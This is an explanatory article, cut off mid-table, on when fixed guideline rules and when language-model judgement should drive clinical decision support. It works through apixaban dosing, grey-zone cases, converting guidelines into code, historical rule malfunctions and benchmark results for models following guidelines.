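# Clinical decision support with language models: when guideline rules should decide and when model judgement is acceptable

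## What rules and language models each do in clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. It may warn that two drugs on the medication list interact, remind a doctor that a blood test is overdue, propose a dose, or list the diagnoses that fit a set of symptoms. The designers of the earliest systems expected a clinician to enter the facts, wait for the right answer and act on it. Designers now usually give the software the smaller role of making suggestions, which the clinician checks, discarding what is wrong before signing the order.

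Much of the advice comes from clinical practice guidelines, which are sets of recommendations from medical societies or health authorities on how to care for patients with a given condition. *Personalized Patient Care under Uncertainty* (2024), a set of lecture slides critical of guideline developers who rely solely or mainly on randomised trials, notes that dictionaries typically define a "guideline" as a suggestion. A programmer who codes a suggestion as a fixed rule makes it firmer than the guideline's text.

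### An alert and a generated answer

A deterministic rule is explicit guideline logic that ordinary code runs, so the same inputs always give the same output. It is usually an if-then statement, such as "if the patient takes drug X and drug Y, then warn the prescriber." The rule executor is the program that applies the rules to a patient's recorded facts to reach a recommendation.

Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York, for example, wrote three rules for digoxin, a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms when the patient's potassium is low. One runs whenever the computer stores a pharmacy order for digoxin, the second when it stores a potassium result, and the third when it stores a digoxin level. If the stored values meet a rule's condition, the clinician's screen shows a message that a person wrote before the patient arrived.

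A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which fragment of text comes next, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. A clinician can give it the admission note, the medication list and a question, and it will produce a recommendation with reasons. Model judgement is a recommendation the model reaches this way, by weighing the case in text without a fixed procedure.

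Whoever writes a rule can list every message it could show, and anyone who doubts a message can trace it to a stored value and a line of code. A language model's recommendation may look the same on screen, as a few lines beside the order, but nobody can list every recommendation the model could produce. Its answer may change when a clinician words the note differently or, in many configurations, asks the same question twice. The reasons it gives are also generated text and need not match the computation that produced the recommendation.

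Rules are predictable, but they use limited information about the patient. For example, if a nurse records in a free-text note that the patient keeps skipping the evening tablet, a dosing rule that reads only age, weight and a blood result will miss this. A language model can take it into account if the note is included in its input.

Rules and language models also fail in different ways. A faulty rule is wrong in the same way for every patient it matches, which spreads the harm but makes the fault easier to find. Errors in generated text vary from one answer to the next. In *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator*, Hanna and Medford (2025) list problems with AI already in hospitals, including text that leaves out facts or adds false ones. They also list frequent false positives, which contribute to alert fatigue, where clinicians who receive too many warnings start to pay less attention to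 all of them.

### From expert systems to assistants inside the record

Computers have advised doctors for more than half a century, and they have never relied on rules alone. The Leeds Abdominal Pain System, which went into service in 1971, calculated the probability of each diagnosis from the patient's symptoms. Its reported accuracy was 91.8%, against 79.6% for the clinicians. In the same decade, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, an expert system that chose antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules supplied by specialists. Between 1989 and 1993, Columbia-Presbyterian and IBM developed Arden Syntax, a common language for writing such rules so that hospitals could share them. Its unit is the Medical Logic Module, which holds the logic for a single decision. The digoxin rules are modules of this kind. Arden Syntax became a published standard in 1992, and Health Level Seven, which now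 maintains it, released version 3.0 in October 2023.

Hanna and Medford, two infectious disease physicians who also work in hospital informatics, describe what came next. Machine learning brought models that predict events such as sepsis from structured data, but these often performed poorly when other hospitals tested them. Language models followed, and they already draft visit notes from recorded conversations, summarise charts and help write messages to patients. The newest tools are agents, which combine a language model with live data retrieval and can carry out tasks. Vendors increasingly build them into the electronic health record.

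Hanna and Medford write that rule-based systems enforce standard practice effectively but adapt badly and struggle when a decision depends on context. This is an informed opinion from a perspective article, not a measurement, and it describes the end of 2025. Assistants have changed since then. The tools they list as entering practice include both deterministic algorithms for antimicrobial resistance and ambient note-takers, so newer methods have joined the rules without displacing them.

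### One patient, two questions

An 82-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation comes into hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form and cause a stroke, and the patient takes the anticoagulant apixaban (Eliquis) to prevent clots. The patient weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

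One question is the dose. The answer comes from the drug's US label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, in the version of April 2025. A label is a regulatory text and not a guideline, but its logic has the same form. For nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, which is the kind this patient has, the recommended dose is 5 mg twice daily. It falls to 2.5 mg twice daily in patients with at least two of these characteristics: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. Let each criterion count 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not:

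- *a* = 1 if age ≥ 80 years
- *w* = 1 if weight ≤ 60 kg
- *c* = 1 if creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL
- dose = 2.5 mg twice daily if *a* + *w* + *c* ≥ 2, otherwise 5 mg twice daily

For this patient the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. Choosing the dose requires no model judgement. The three criteria allow eight combinations, four of which lead to the lower dose, and a tester can check all eight in a few minutes.

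However, a small change in a measurement near a threshold can change the rule's output. The creatinine does not count towards the reduction, so the reduction depends entirely on age and weight. After several litres of intravenous fluid, the ward scale might show 61 kg, and the rule would then return 5 mg. The code would be working as written, but someone must decide beforehand which weight it should use.

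Unit errors can also make a coded rule give the wrong dose. A creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL is about 115 micromoles per litre, the unit many countries use. If a hospital stores creatinine in micromoles per litre and its programmer forgets the conversion, the code compares 115 with 1.5, and almost every patient meets the criterion. The 82-year-old would still get the right dose, so that case wouldn't reveal the error, but a 70-year-old with the same weight and creatinine would get half the dose the label recommends.

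The executor also has to know why the patient takes apixaban. For a deep vein thrombosis, the label prescribes 10 mg twice daily for a week and then 5 mg, and its dosing instructions include no reduction for age, weight or creatinine. Ketoconazole and similar medicines raise the level of apixaban in the blood, so a patient on 5 mg should take half the dose if they also take one of these medicines, and a patient already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. These conditions are more complicated than the first rule, but rules can still handle them.

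The other question is when to restart apixaban after the bleed. The decision to stop is easy because the label lists active pathological bleeding as a contraindication and calls for stopping the drug. Restarting requires weighing the higher risk of clots from stopping early, described in the label's boxed warning, against the risk of fatal haemorrhage from taking the drug, described in its bleeding warning. Neither the bleeding warning nor the dosing instructions specify how many days to wait after a bleed.

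The closest guidance in the apixaban label is about planned surgery, after which clinicians should restart the drug "as soon as adequate hemostasis has been established", meaning once the bleeding is under control. Clinicians have to judge what is "adequate", because the record has no field for it. A language model could easily apply this guidance to the bleeding patient in a fluent recommendation, and a reader would need to have the label open to notice that the original sentence was about planned surgery.

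| Question about the patient | What the label provides | Can code answer it from the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue apixaban during the bleed? | No; active pathological bleeding is a contraindication | Yes, once someone has recorded the bleed as active |
| Which dose, if the drug resumes? | 2.5 mg twice daily | Yes |
| Give prothrombin complex concentrate, a clotting-factor product? | Clinicians may consider it, though clinical studies have not evaluated it | No |
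| When to restart after the bleed? | No interval | No |

Even if a drug's label gives no interval for restarting it after a bleed, a specialist society's guideline could set one. The timing is open to judgement only as far as such guidelines leave it to the clinician, who might choose within a range of days based on where the bleeding came from, how high the stroke risk is and whether the patient fears bleeding or stroke more.

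### What makes a case grey

C. David Naylor's 1995 essay in *The Lancet*, "Grey zones of clinical practice", is the usual reference for questions of this sort. Naylor argued that evidence-based medicine, then a growing movement to ground care in systematic research, offers little help where the evidence on the risks and benefits of competing options is incomplete or contradictory. *Narratives in the medicolegal field*, a study of physicians in medical dispute mediation in Taiwan, takes up Naylor's further point that halfway technologies, which manage a disease without curing it, blur the boundaries of evidence-based medicine and enlarge the grey areas.

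Later writers have used "grey zone" in much the same sense. A commentary quoted in OncLive's *Practicing Oncology in the Gray Zone* describes grey zones as areas where an intervention is "neither clearly effective nor clearly ineffective".

The scoping review *What aspects of clinical uncertainty are addressed by published competencies in evidence-based medicine?* distinguishes uncertainty due to probability (future events are partly random), ambiguity (the information is unreliable or inadequate) and complexity (features of the case make it hard to understand). The bleeding patient could present all three. Better trials of restart timing would reduce the ambiguity, but some uncertainty would remain however much research was done, because trials would not show whether this particular patient will bleed again.

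Software needs a narrower definition that someone can check against a document. A grey-zone case is one for which the applicable guidelines give no single clear recommendation, because they don't address it, are vague or conflict. This definition depends on the text of the guideline rather than the evidence, and the two can differ. If a committee makes a firm recommendation on weak evidence, the case is not grey by this definition, although Naylor would probably have counted it as grey. Conversely, there may be good evidence that no guideline yet includes.

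It is hard to say how many patients fall outside the part of a guideline that is clear. Greenhalgh (1999), in *Narrative based medicine in an evidence based world*, cites Julian Tudor Hart's observation that only 10% of patients in primary care have hypertension isolated and uncomplicated enough for a standard guideline. If that held generally, rules would settle a small minority of cases. But this is a single observation from 1993 about one disease, and a guideline with branches for diabetes or kidney disease would cover more people than one written for hypertension alone. Greenhalgh's own conclusion, which is more cautious and will probably hold up better, is that some answers to a clinical question are certainly wrong, but it is often impossible to define a single answer that is right in every context.

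Greenhalgh also reports that clinicians' agreement on routine findings, such as whether a foot pulse is present or whether diabetic eye disease is mild or severe, is only about 50% beyond chance. A rule that uses such a finding will treat the same input the same way every time, but its output can still depend on which clinician made the finding. The apixaban dosing rule is unusual in largely avoiding this problem, because its inputs are a birth date and two measurements.

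### Three places a decision can go

A system with both rules and a language model can send a question to the rules, to the model or to the clinician. The clinician remains responsible for the order in every case, but the screen may show a recommendation from the rules, one from the model, or none. For the 82-year-old, the rules can supply the dose. The model can propose a restart date, or the system can set out the relevant facts and leave the date to the treating doctor.

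Hanna and Medford would divide the work by difficulty. They think AI may safely take on simple, well-defined tasks first, such as flagging inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. They expect complex decisions, such as those about infections with atypical presentations in patients with weak immune systems, to still benefit from human judgement. This division is sensible, but it leaves cases of intermediate difficulty unassigned. It also assumes that someone can tell whether a case is simple or complex before deciding it.

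A case in Greenhalgh's essay shows how hard that can be. A mother telephoned a general practitioner in Cardiff and said her little girl had diarrhoea and was "behaving strangely". Diarrhoea in a previously well child is generally viral and passes without treatment, so the case seemed easy. But the doctor, who knew the family, broke off morning surgery to visit. The girl had meningococcal meningitis, which the doctor had seen only once in 96,000 consultations. Greenhalgh suggests that the word "strangely" may have been the clue, since parents rarely use it of minor illness.

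A rule with fields for rash and neck stiffness would have had no input. A language model could have taken the word as input, but it would have lacked the doctor's knowledge that the family rarely complained and the mother was sensible. The story also describes a hunch that proved correct, and nobody counted the visits that found an ordinary stomach upset.

So the system needs a signal for each case. One, available before any model runs, is whether a rule applies to the patient and the record holds every fact the rule requires. Another is a confidence signal, a number meant to show how likely the model's answer is to be right. Designers can set a threshold below which the system hands the decision to a clinician rather than relying on the model's answer alone.

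A system that tries the rules first, then the model, then the clinician can fail if a rule matches the patient's record but doesn't suit the patient, if the model is confident but wrong, or if the clinician accepts the output without checking it. Evidence on each of these failures is needed to settle who should decide which cases, and what signal should be used to assign them.

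## Turning a guideline into rules a computer can run

The apixaban dosing rule was easy to write because the drug's label gives three measurements and a cut-off for each. Guidelines are rarely this simple. They run to many pages, and the condition that limits a recommendation may be in a heading or flowchart far from it. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that software that reads such a document in one pass often fails to connect a branch on one page with its continuation on another. Someone has to restore those links before ordinary code can follow them.

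### From guideline text to a tested rule

The first step is to find the sentences that recommend something for an identifiable group of patients. *MedGuideX* (2026), a project that compiles guidelines into code, splits each document into passages and has a language model extract the population, clinical condition, action, exceptions and evidence grade. It then discards anything that names no concrete action or doesn't fit the form "if this condition, then this action". Some of a guideline is always lost at this step. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) worked with cancer guidelines from NICE, which issues national guidance in England and Wales. One recommendation tells regional cancer alliances to arrange rapid access to a type of scan. No patient's record could trigger that recommendation, because it is addressed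 to an organisation.

Next, the rule writers list the decision factors, which are the facts a recommendation depends on. For example, NICE recommends that clinicians consider an urgent CT scan for pancreatic cancer in people aged 60 and over who have weight loss and at least one of seven other features, such as back pain or new-onset diabetes. That recommendation has nine factors, one of which, age, is a number.

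Each factor also needs a list of permitted values. The factors and their values define the structured patient state, the list of named facts that the rules need as input. For a symptom, adding "unknown" to yes and no lets the rule distinguish a patient without back pain from a patient nobody asked. These lists can be wrong. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in which alerts appeared wrongly or failed to appear. A common cause was a list of drug routes that included some, such as eye drops, that deliver little of the drug to the rest of the body.

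With the values fixed, the NICE recommendation becomes a short rule:

```
RULE    urgent CT for suspected pancreatic cancer
SOURCE  NICE suspected cancer guideline, edition and date

INPUTS  age:          whole years, or unknown
        weight_loss:  yes / no / unknown
        features:     diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain,
                      nausea, vomiting, constipation,
                      new-onset diabetes
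                      (each yes / no / unknown)

if age is known and age < 60     -> rule does not apply
else if weight_loss = no         -> rule does not apply
else if all seven features = no  -> rule does not apply
else if age >= 60
    and weight_loss = yes
    and at least one feature = yes
        -> "Consider an urgent CT scan, within 2 weeks.
            If CT is not available, an urgent ultrasound."
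else    -> "Cannot decide. Missing: " + list of unknown inputs
```

A 72-year-old with weight loss and nausea gets the recommendation even if nobody has asked about back pain, because one feature is enough. The last line applies only to patients whose missing facts could still change the outcome. In a full guideline, many such rules form a decision tree. Each node tests one factor or a small group of factors, and the result determines the next node until the path ends in a recommendation.

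The rule then needs to be tested. If age counts only as under 60 or not, and every other factor is yes or no, the rule has 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs, of which 127 lead to the scan. Allowing "unknown" raises the total to 3⁹ = 19,683. A program can test all of them, but the most useful test patients are those at the boundaries of the rule's conditions. Gupta and colleagues gave their language model instructions that include a sample translation of this recommendation. The sample sets the age condition at over 60 instead of 60 and over, and it requires the weight loss to be "unexplained", a word missing from the recommendation as they quote it. The generated rule printed in the paper has neither error. Test patients aged 45 and 75 would not have exposed the age error, but a patient aged exactly 60 would.

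Clinicians have to approve the coded rules, and most don't read code. Gupta and colleagues showed their reviewers the original sentence, the coded rule and a plain-English version together, so they could notice a missing word. The approved rule then needs a version number tied to an edition of the guideline, because guidelines change. NICE published its suspected cancer guideline in June 2015 and was still updating it in 2026.

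### Language models as rule writers

With Arden Syntax and the rule languages that followed it, people did all this by hand. Language models now write many of the drafts. For example, in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write the rule code for their system, MedDEx. They then audited, tested and reviewed the code themselves, without independent clinical validation.

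Gupta and colleagues had clinicians rate rules drafted by a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model first listed the medical terms in a guideline, then defined the relations between them ("have" a symptom, "offer" a scan), and then wrote the rules, so a person could correct each stage before the next. It produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. The model rarely invented content. Its usual fault was leaving something out, such as the word "urgent" or the name of the disease to watch for when it recommended surveillance.

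According to the paper's abstract, most recommendations were translated correctly. For lung cancer, the three reviewers rated only 54.8% of the translations fully correct on average. The figure was 58.2% when the model was asked for the rules in a single step, which is not a statistically significant difference. Many of the remaining rules were usable but incomplete, so the translations are a helpful first draft, but somebody still has to compare every line with the guideline.

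Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, gave models the harder task of writing COVID-19 triage rules from general knowledge rather than from a guideline. Their benchmark was PiMS, a monitoring system deployed in two hospitals, whose rules senior clinicians had written by hand. PiMS labels each set of symptoms and vital signs red (high risk), green (low risk) or uncertain (data missing), and amber if no other label applies. The team ran the model-written rules on data from 109 patients, for whom PiMS had made 3,277 assessments, and counted how often the labels matched. The paper calls this accuracy, but it measures agreement with PiMS and doesn't show whether either set of rules identified the patients who became seriously ill.

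In the first part of the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose the decision factors themselves. Many of the resulting rules concerned screening and public health measures, including mask wearing and curfew violations. Even with the most productive prompt, which contained a worked example from fraud detection, only six of 20 rule sets used factors comparable to those in PiMS. Those six agreed with PiMS on 1.7% to 26.4% of assessments.

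For the second part, the researchers listed the PiMS factors and their scales in the prompt. Eight models wrote ten rule sets for each of six prompting styles. Average agreement ranged from 31.6% for Gemini, when told to act as a clinician, to 81.7% for Grok-4, when prompted in stages from a protocol to monitoring rules to code. With the fraud-detection prompt, GPT-3.5 rose from a best result of 26.4% to an average of 42.9%. Naming the factors, which these models did badly, seems to be a large part of the clinicians' contribution.

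The drafts also varied widely around these averages. When the team prompted Claude 4 Sonnet to reason step by step, its ten rule sets agreed with PiMS on between 2.3% and 85.3% of assessments. Each set would behave consistently once installed, but chance would determine which one a hospital got. Many were also much too simple. PiMS has 41 conditional rules, while the models' medians ranged from 4 to 27, and the generated rules often failed to label incomplete data as uncertain. The newest models in the study date from 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date. The case for generating several drafts and comparing them is more likely to still hold.

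In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to translate guidelines on headache, low back pain and suspected prostate cancer into decision trees with a fixed format. Some nodes check for a single feature, such as a thunderclap headache, while others check whether enough features are present, such as at least two of three in the migraine criteria. The researchers compared the trees with the guidelines and found that the model sometimes got the required number of criteria wrong and captured conditions about time less precisely than symptoms. They then revised the prompts and generated the trees again.

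CPGPrompt runs a tree by putting each node's question to GPT-4o and following the branch for its answer, so the branching is fixed but the answers depend on the model's judgement. The team tested it five times on 323 synthetic patient notes, and it missed nobody who needed a referral. However, all 99 back pain notes and 91 of the 96 prostate notes described patients who needed one, so a program that referred everybody would have done almost as well on those notes. The headache notes included 30 patients who needed no referral, and the reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system referred 21 or 22 of them.

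Choosing the right pathway was harder. CPGPrompt's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and mistaken answers, was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headache. The prostate guideline relies largely on blood test thresholds, while the headache guideline depends on described symptoms, and the model handled phrases such as "denies neurological deficits" poorly.

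Another problem with the test is that a language model wrote the patient notes from the decision trees, so a tree that misstated its guideline could still have scored well. Three clinicians reviewed ten notes from each set and found no major errors, which offers some reassurance about the notes but little about the trees.

### Where the rules run out

Even a perfect translation into code keeps the guideline's gaps. The CT rule ends in "consider", which NICE uses for a weaker recommendation than "offer". Code can identify which patients the advice covers, but not whether a particular patient should have the scan.

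Other vague terms become inputs to the rules. NICE suggests a needle biopsy of a pancreatic cyst if clinicians need more information on the likelihood of malignancy. In the sample translation by Gupta and colleagues, both this need and "inherited high risk" are facts that are either present or absent. The rule is deterministic, but the clinician or language model filling in these fields has to make the difficult decision first.

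Missing inputs cause errors that are harder to notice. The logic language that Gupta and colleagues used treats any fact absent from the program as false. If nobody recorded whether the 72-year-old had nausea or any of the other features, a rule written that way does not fire, just as it would not for a patient who had none of them. Gupta and colleagues warn that real records are incomplete and that a deployed system would have to separate "absent" from "unknown". The extra value in the pseudocode does this, but the clinician has to answer more questions.

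When a patient has several diseases, guidelines that are clear individually may be unclear in combination. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) examined 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rewrote each drug recommendation as a condition and an action. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true at once, then compared the rules in pairs to determine whether any patient could meet both conditions and whether any could meet one without the other. Where the actions clashed, these results determined which of three types of conflict it was. In the table, eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower values are worse.

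| Type of conflict | How the two conditions relate | Example | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Same patients | eGFR below 15 or dialysis: continue the SGLT2 inhibitor / stop it | 37 |
| Implication | One group lies inside the other | eGFR below 30: metformin contraindicated / eGFR below 45: avoid metformin | 115 |
| Local | The groups overlap | Diabetes with eGFR 30–45: recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor / low blood pressure with symptoms: contraindicated | 2,442 |

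By these counts, 94% of the conflicts are local, although the paper's text gives 90.6%. Most therefore arise only in patients who meet two conditions at once, and a committee writing about one disease could easily overlook them. The figures count pairs of rules, not patients, and clinicians could easily resolve some of the pairs. A clinician who reads that symptomatic low blood pressure rules out a drug will normally withhold it, even if the kidney guideline recommends it. But the rule executor will return both the recommendation and the contraindication unless someone specifies that the contraindication takes priority.

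Errors in the translation step limit how much we can trust such a search. An expert checked 565 of the generated rules and found that 80.1% matched the source exactly. The most common error was lost context. For example, a recommendation under a heading about type 2 diabetes became a rule for everybody. The researchers corrected these errors before counting conflicts.

They also compared the uncorrected system with language models working directly from the text, using 226 pairs of rules. The system scored an F1 of 0.861 for detecting conflicts, against 0.298 for GPT-5, which found only 19% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because the researchers built the test set from its output and then had clinical experts correct it, so the test set probably left out conflicts the system had missed. The gap is still very wide, though GPT-5 is no longer a leading model and newer ones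 may do better.

The paper describes a way to detect conflicts, although its title includes the word "resolution". Guideline writers or a hospital must still decide which recommendation prevails. Until they do, a patient who meets both conditions is a grey-zone case, even though each rule is clear on its own.

### When a fixed rule is wrong

A faulty rule is as consistent as a correct one, so being fixed does not make a rule safe. A small example comes from the 20 patient descriptions on which Gupta and colleagues ran their pancreatic cancer rules. Recommendation 1.1.5 should have appeared for seven of the patients but appeared for none, which accounts for seven of the 18 recommendations the system missed. The fault may lie in the rule or in the facts the model extracted for it. Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors to extraction.

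Even a fault this consistent can go unnoticed. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe one that lasted more than three years at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It affected an alert for patients taking amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had no recent test result. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

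Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got none, but the rule would not have produced alerts for their first year anyway, and the number of alerts fell too gradually for anyone to notice. One of the researchers discovered the fault by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating the system. The team estimates that 9,774 of about 33,000 expected alerts never appeared. The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can generate many alerts. The study did not count cases of thyroid disease that went undetected.

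The amiodarone rule failed because it was not updated when the data around it changed. Another rule at the hospital, which reminded clinicians to test two-year-olds for lead as Massachusetts law requires, stopped working after someone edited it, apparently by mistake. The edited rule included two conditions, on sex and smoking status, that had no values to match and so were always false, which stopped the alert for 850 days. Wright and colleagues estimate that about 177,000 reminders were not sent. The staff's edit log had no entry for the change and the automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to see how the rule had been written.

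Such faults also occur outside Boston. In a survey by the same team, 27 of the 29 chief medical information officers who responded had seen at least one malfunction, although the sample was small and not representative. Most had learned of the faults from users, who complain about absurd alerts much more readily than about missing ones. For example, staff immediately reported the problem when a software upgrade at the Boston hospital produced reminders to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy.

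QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and many British general practitioners used a version built into their record software, SystmOne. In April 2016 the supplier, TPP, found that the software had been translating some diagnosis codes wrongly. According to an incident notice carried by Pulse, a publication for general practitioners, scores since 2009 may have been inaccurate. The formula was sound, and doctors who typed in patients' details by hand got the right score.

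Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports that all those patients needed a review, mostly on paper, and that only a "handful" had crossed a treatment threshold because of the error. The regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk low. Because the software was deterministic, the supplier had the advantage of being able to identify the patients whose scores might be wrong once it understood the fault.

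Changes in medical knowledge can also make a rule outdated. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists new clinical recommendations among the causes of alerts that misfire and that clinicians then override. A rule that correctly applies a superseded edition of a guideline will pass every test written for that edition, so someone has to watch for new editions and update both the rule and its tests.

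For the other faults, Wright and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests for every rule after any change, and having someone other than the rule's author run them. They also want hospitals to monitor how often each alert appears. The team found the lead-test fault this way, by plotting the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and seeing one fall to zero.

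## Whether the model or the rules should execute the guideline

Once a hospital has coded and tested a guideline, it can apply it to each patient using either a language model with the guideline's text in its prompt or a rule executor that runs the code. In both cases, a model usually has to read the notes first, because many of the facts a guideline needs appear only in free text. The choice is therefore about how to get from those facts to a recommendation. For guidelines with explicit logic, the evidence favours using code for this step, but most of that evidence comes from small or older models. Code also gives poor recommendations when it receives the wrong facts.

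### Models that follow the guideline themselves

Early results were poor. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 2,400 real cases of acute abdominal pain caused by appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. Three of the models started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before naming a diagnosis and treatment. Their average diagnostic accuracy was between 45.5% and 54.9%. When they received all the information at the start, accuracy rose to between 58.8% and 67.8%. Doctors given the same information for 80 of the patients averaged about 90%.

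The models also followed guidelines poorly. None consistently ordered every type of blood test the guidelines require, and they rarely recommended removing part of the bowel when diverticulitis had perforated it. When Hager and colleagues gave them test results with the normal range and asked whether each result was low, normal or high, Llama 2 Chat recognised 26.5% of the low results, and the best of the three models recognised 70.2%. Ordinary code makes this comparison without error. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

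Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, draws on 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. GPT-5.2 converted each guideline into a decision tree and wrote a patient case for each path through the tree. The team tested 16 models on 7,458 cases from 440 of the guidelines. They gave the models the full guideline text, so the test didn't depend on recall. They deliberately left out grey-zone cases, so the text determined a single correct outcome for each case.

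In one version of the test, the model received the whole case at once. In the other, it had to ask for the facts, one question at a time, before giving its decision. The table shows the three proprietary models and the open model with the highest accuracy on full cases.

| Model | Correct outcome, full case | Correct outcome, asking for facts | Dialogues completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% | 74.8% |
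| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 26.6% | 95.4% |

Even with the guideline and all the facts, the proprietary models got between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of the cases wrong. When the 16 models had to ask for the facts, their accuracy fell by another 40.5 percentage points on average. Some of that drop came from models that broke the dialogue format and never reached a decision. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nearly every dialogue and still dropped 30 points, so the format explains little of its decline.

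Training a model on medicine did not reliably help. Baichuan-M3-235B, a version of Qwen3-235B with further training in clinical decision-making, was better than the original at asking for facts (35.1% correct) but worse on full cases (66.7%).

Chen and colleagues also measured whether the models followed the guideline's steps. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Mini, rated how well each step in a model's answer matched each step in the reference pathway. An algorithm then aligned the two sequences without changing their order. If *K* is the number of aligned pairs and *C*ₖ is the rating of pair *k*, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match, the pathway consistency cost is the average mismatch:

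- cost = (1/*K*) × Σ (1 − *C*ₖ)

Lower scores are better. When two people compared 200 pairs of pathways by eye, the measure matched their preferences 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

GPT-5.4 departed least from the guideline's steps on full cases, with a deviation score of 28.4%, but its outcomes were among the less accurate. Qwen3-235B had the most accurate outcomes but a deviation score of 41.2%. Models can therefore reach the right recommendation while skipping steps or reversing their order. This matters because a model that recommends the right drug without checking kidney function will make the wrong recommendation when a patient's kidneys are failing.

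Longer reasoning did not improve adherence either. For two of the Qwen3 models, Chen and colleagues compared a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, with a version that answers more directly. The thinking versions had costs of about 50%, against 34% and 37% for the more direct versions, while accuracy was the same or slightly higher. The measure penalises redundant steps, so some of this difference may reflect wordier but harmless answers.

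These figures probably understate what the best models can do now, since the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any tested. Some apparent errors may also come from faults in the reference trees, which a language model wrote, but the team checked pathways and cases from 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 1% of them.

### How MedDEx divides the work

MedDEx, the system that Lu and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves the reading and writing to a language model and has code follow the guideline. It works in three stages:

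1. The model reads the record and fills in the structured patient state, choosing from the permitted values for each fact. If the guideline needs a computed value, such as a cancer stage, the model extracts only the evidence for it.
2. The rule executor computes those values, follows the guideline's decision tree and returns the recommendation or recommendations the guideline permits.
3. The model writes the plan using the record, the patient state and the part of the guideline that the executor selected.

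In symbols, let *x* be the record, *P* the list of facts the guideline needs, and *M* the model:

- (*ŝ*, *e*) = *M*(read, *x*, *P*)
- *s* = *ŝ* ∪ *F*(*e*)
- *O* = *R*(*s*)
- *y* = *M*(write, *x*, *s*, *G*ₒ)

Here *ŝ* holds the facts the model read directly, and *e* is the raw evidence. *F* computes further facts from *e* to complete the patient state *s*. *R* is the rule executor, *O* is the set of permitted recommendations, *G*ₒ is the guideline text for them, and *y* is the finished plan. Only *F* and *R* are deterministic. If *O* contains one recommendation, the model writes it up. If it contains several, the model chooses among them, so the plan still depends on model judgement within the limits set by the rules.

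In one of the paper's cases, a patient has had a 1.8 cm lung cancer removed. The cancer had spread to one of two lymph nodes near the lung's root, and it carries a mutation in the EGFR gene that makes it sensitive to certain drugs. The model records these facts, and code then works out the stage, T1bN1M0, from the size and extent of the tumour (T), the affected lymph nodes (N) and any distant spread (M).

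Next, code checks the patient against nine treatment scenarios in a fixed order. The first five are for cancer that has spread to distant sites, so none applies. The sixth, for patients who have had potentially curative surgery, matches. The model then writes a plan for at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, as the patient's own clinician did.

Two other systems made errors that are easy to locate. MedAgents, in which several copies of a model discuss the case as specialists, never settled on a treatment scenario and suggested chemotherapy or any drug of the relevant class. LCAgent, which also selects the scenario by rule, missed the affected lymph node. One case cannot show how often each system fails, but it does show that a reviewer can trace an error in MedDEx to the reading, the staging, the choice of scenario or the writing.

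### The same facts, followed by a model and by code

Lu and colleagues tested the disputed step alone by giving a model and the rule executor the same patient states and the correct cancer stage, then having each choose one of the nine scenarios. The patients came from LungCURE, a benchmark of 1,000 real lung cancer records that includes the treating clinicians' plans. The researchers first gave the model only a list of scenarios, then added more help one technique at a time.

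| How the scenario was chosen | Exact agreement, all patients | Exact agreement, metastatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
| + the guideline's entry rules, word for word | 59.5% | 49.1% |
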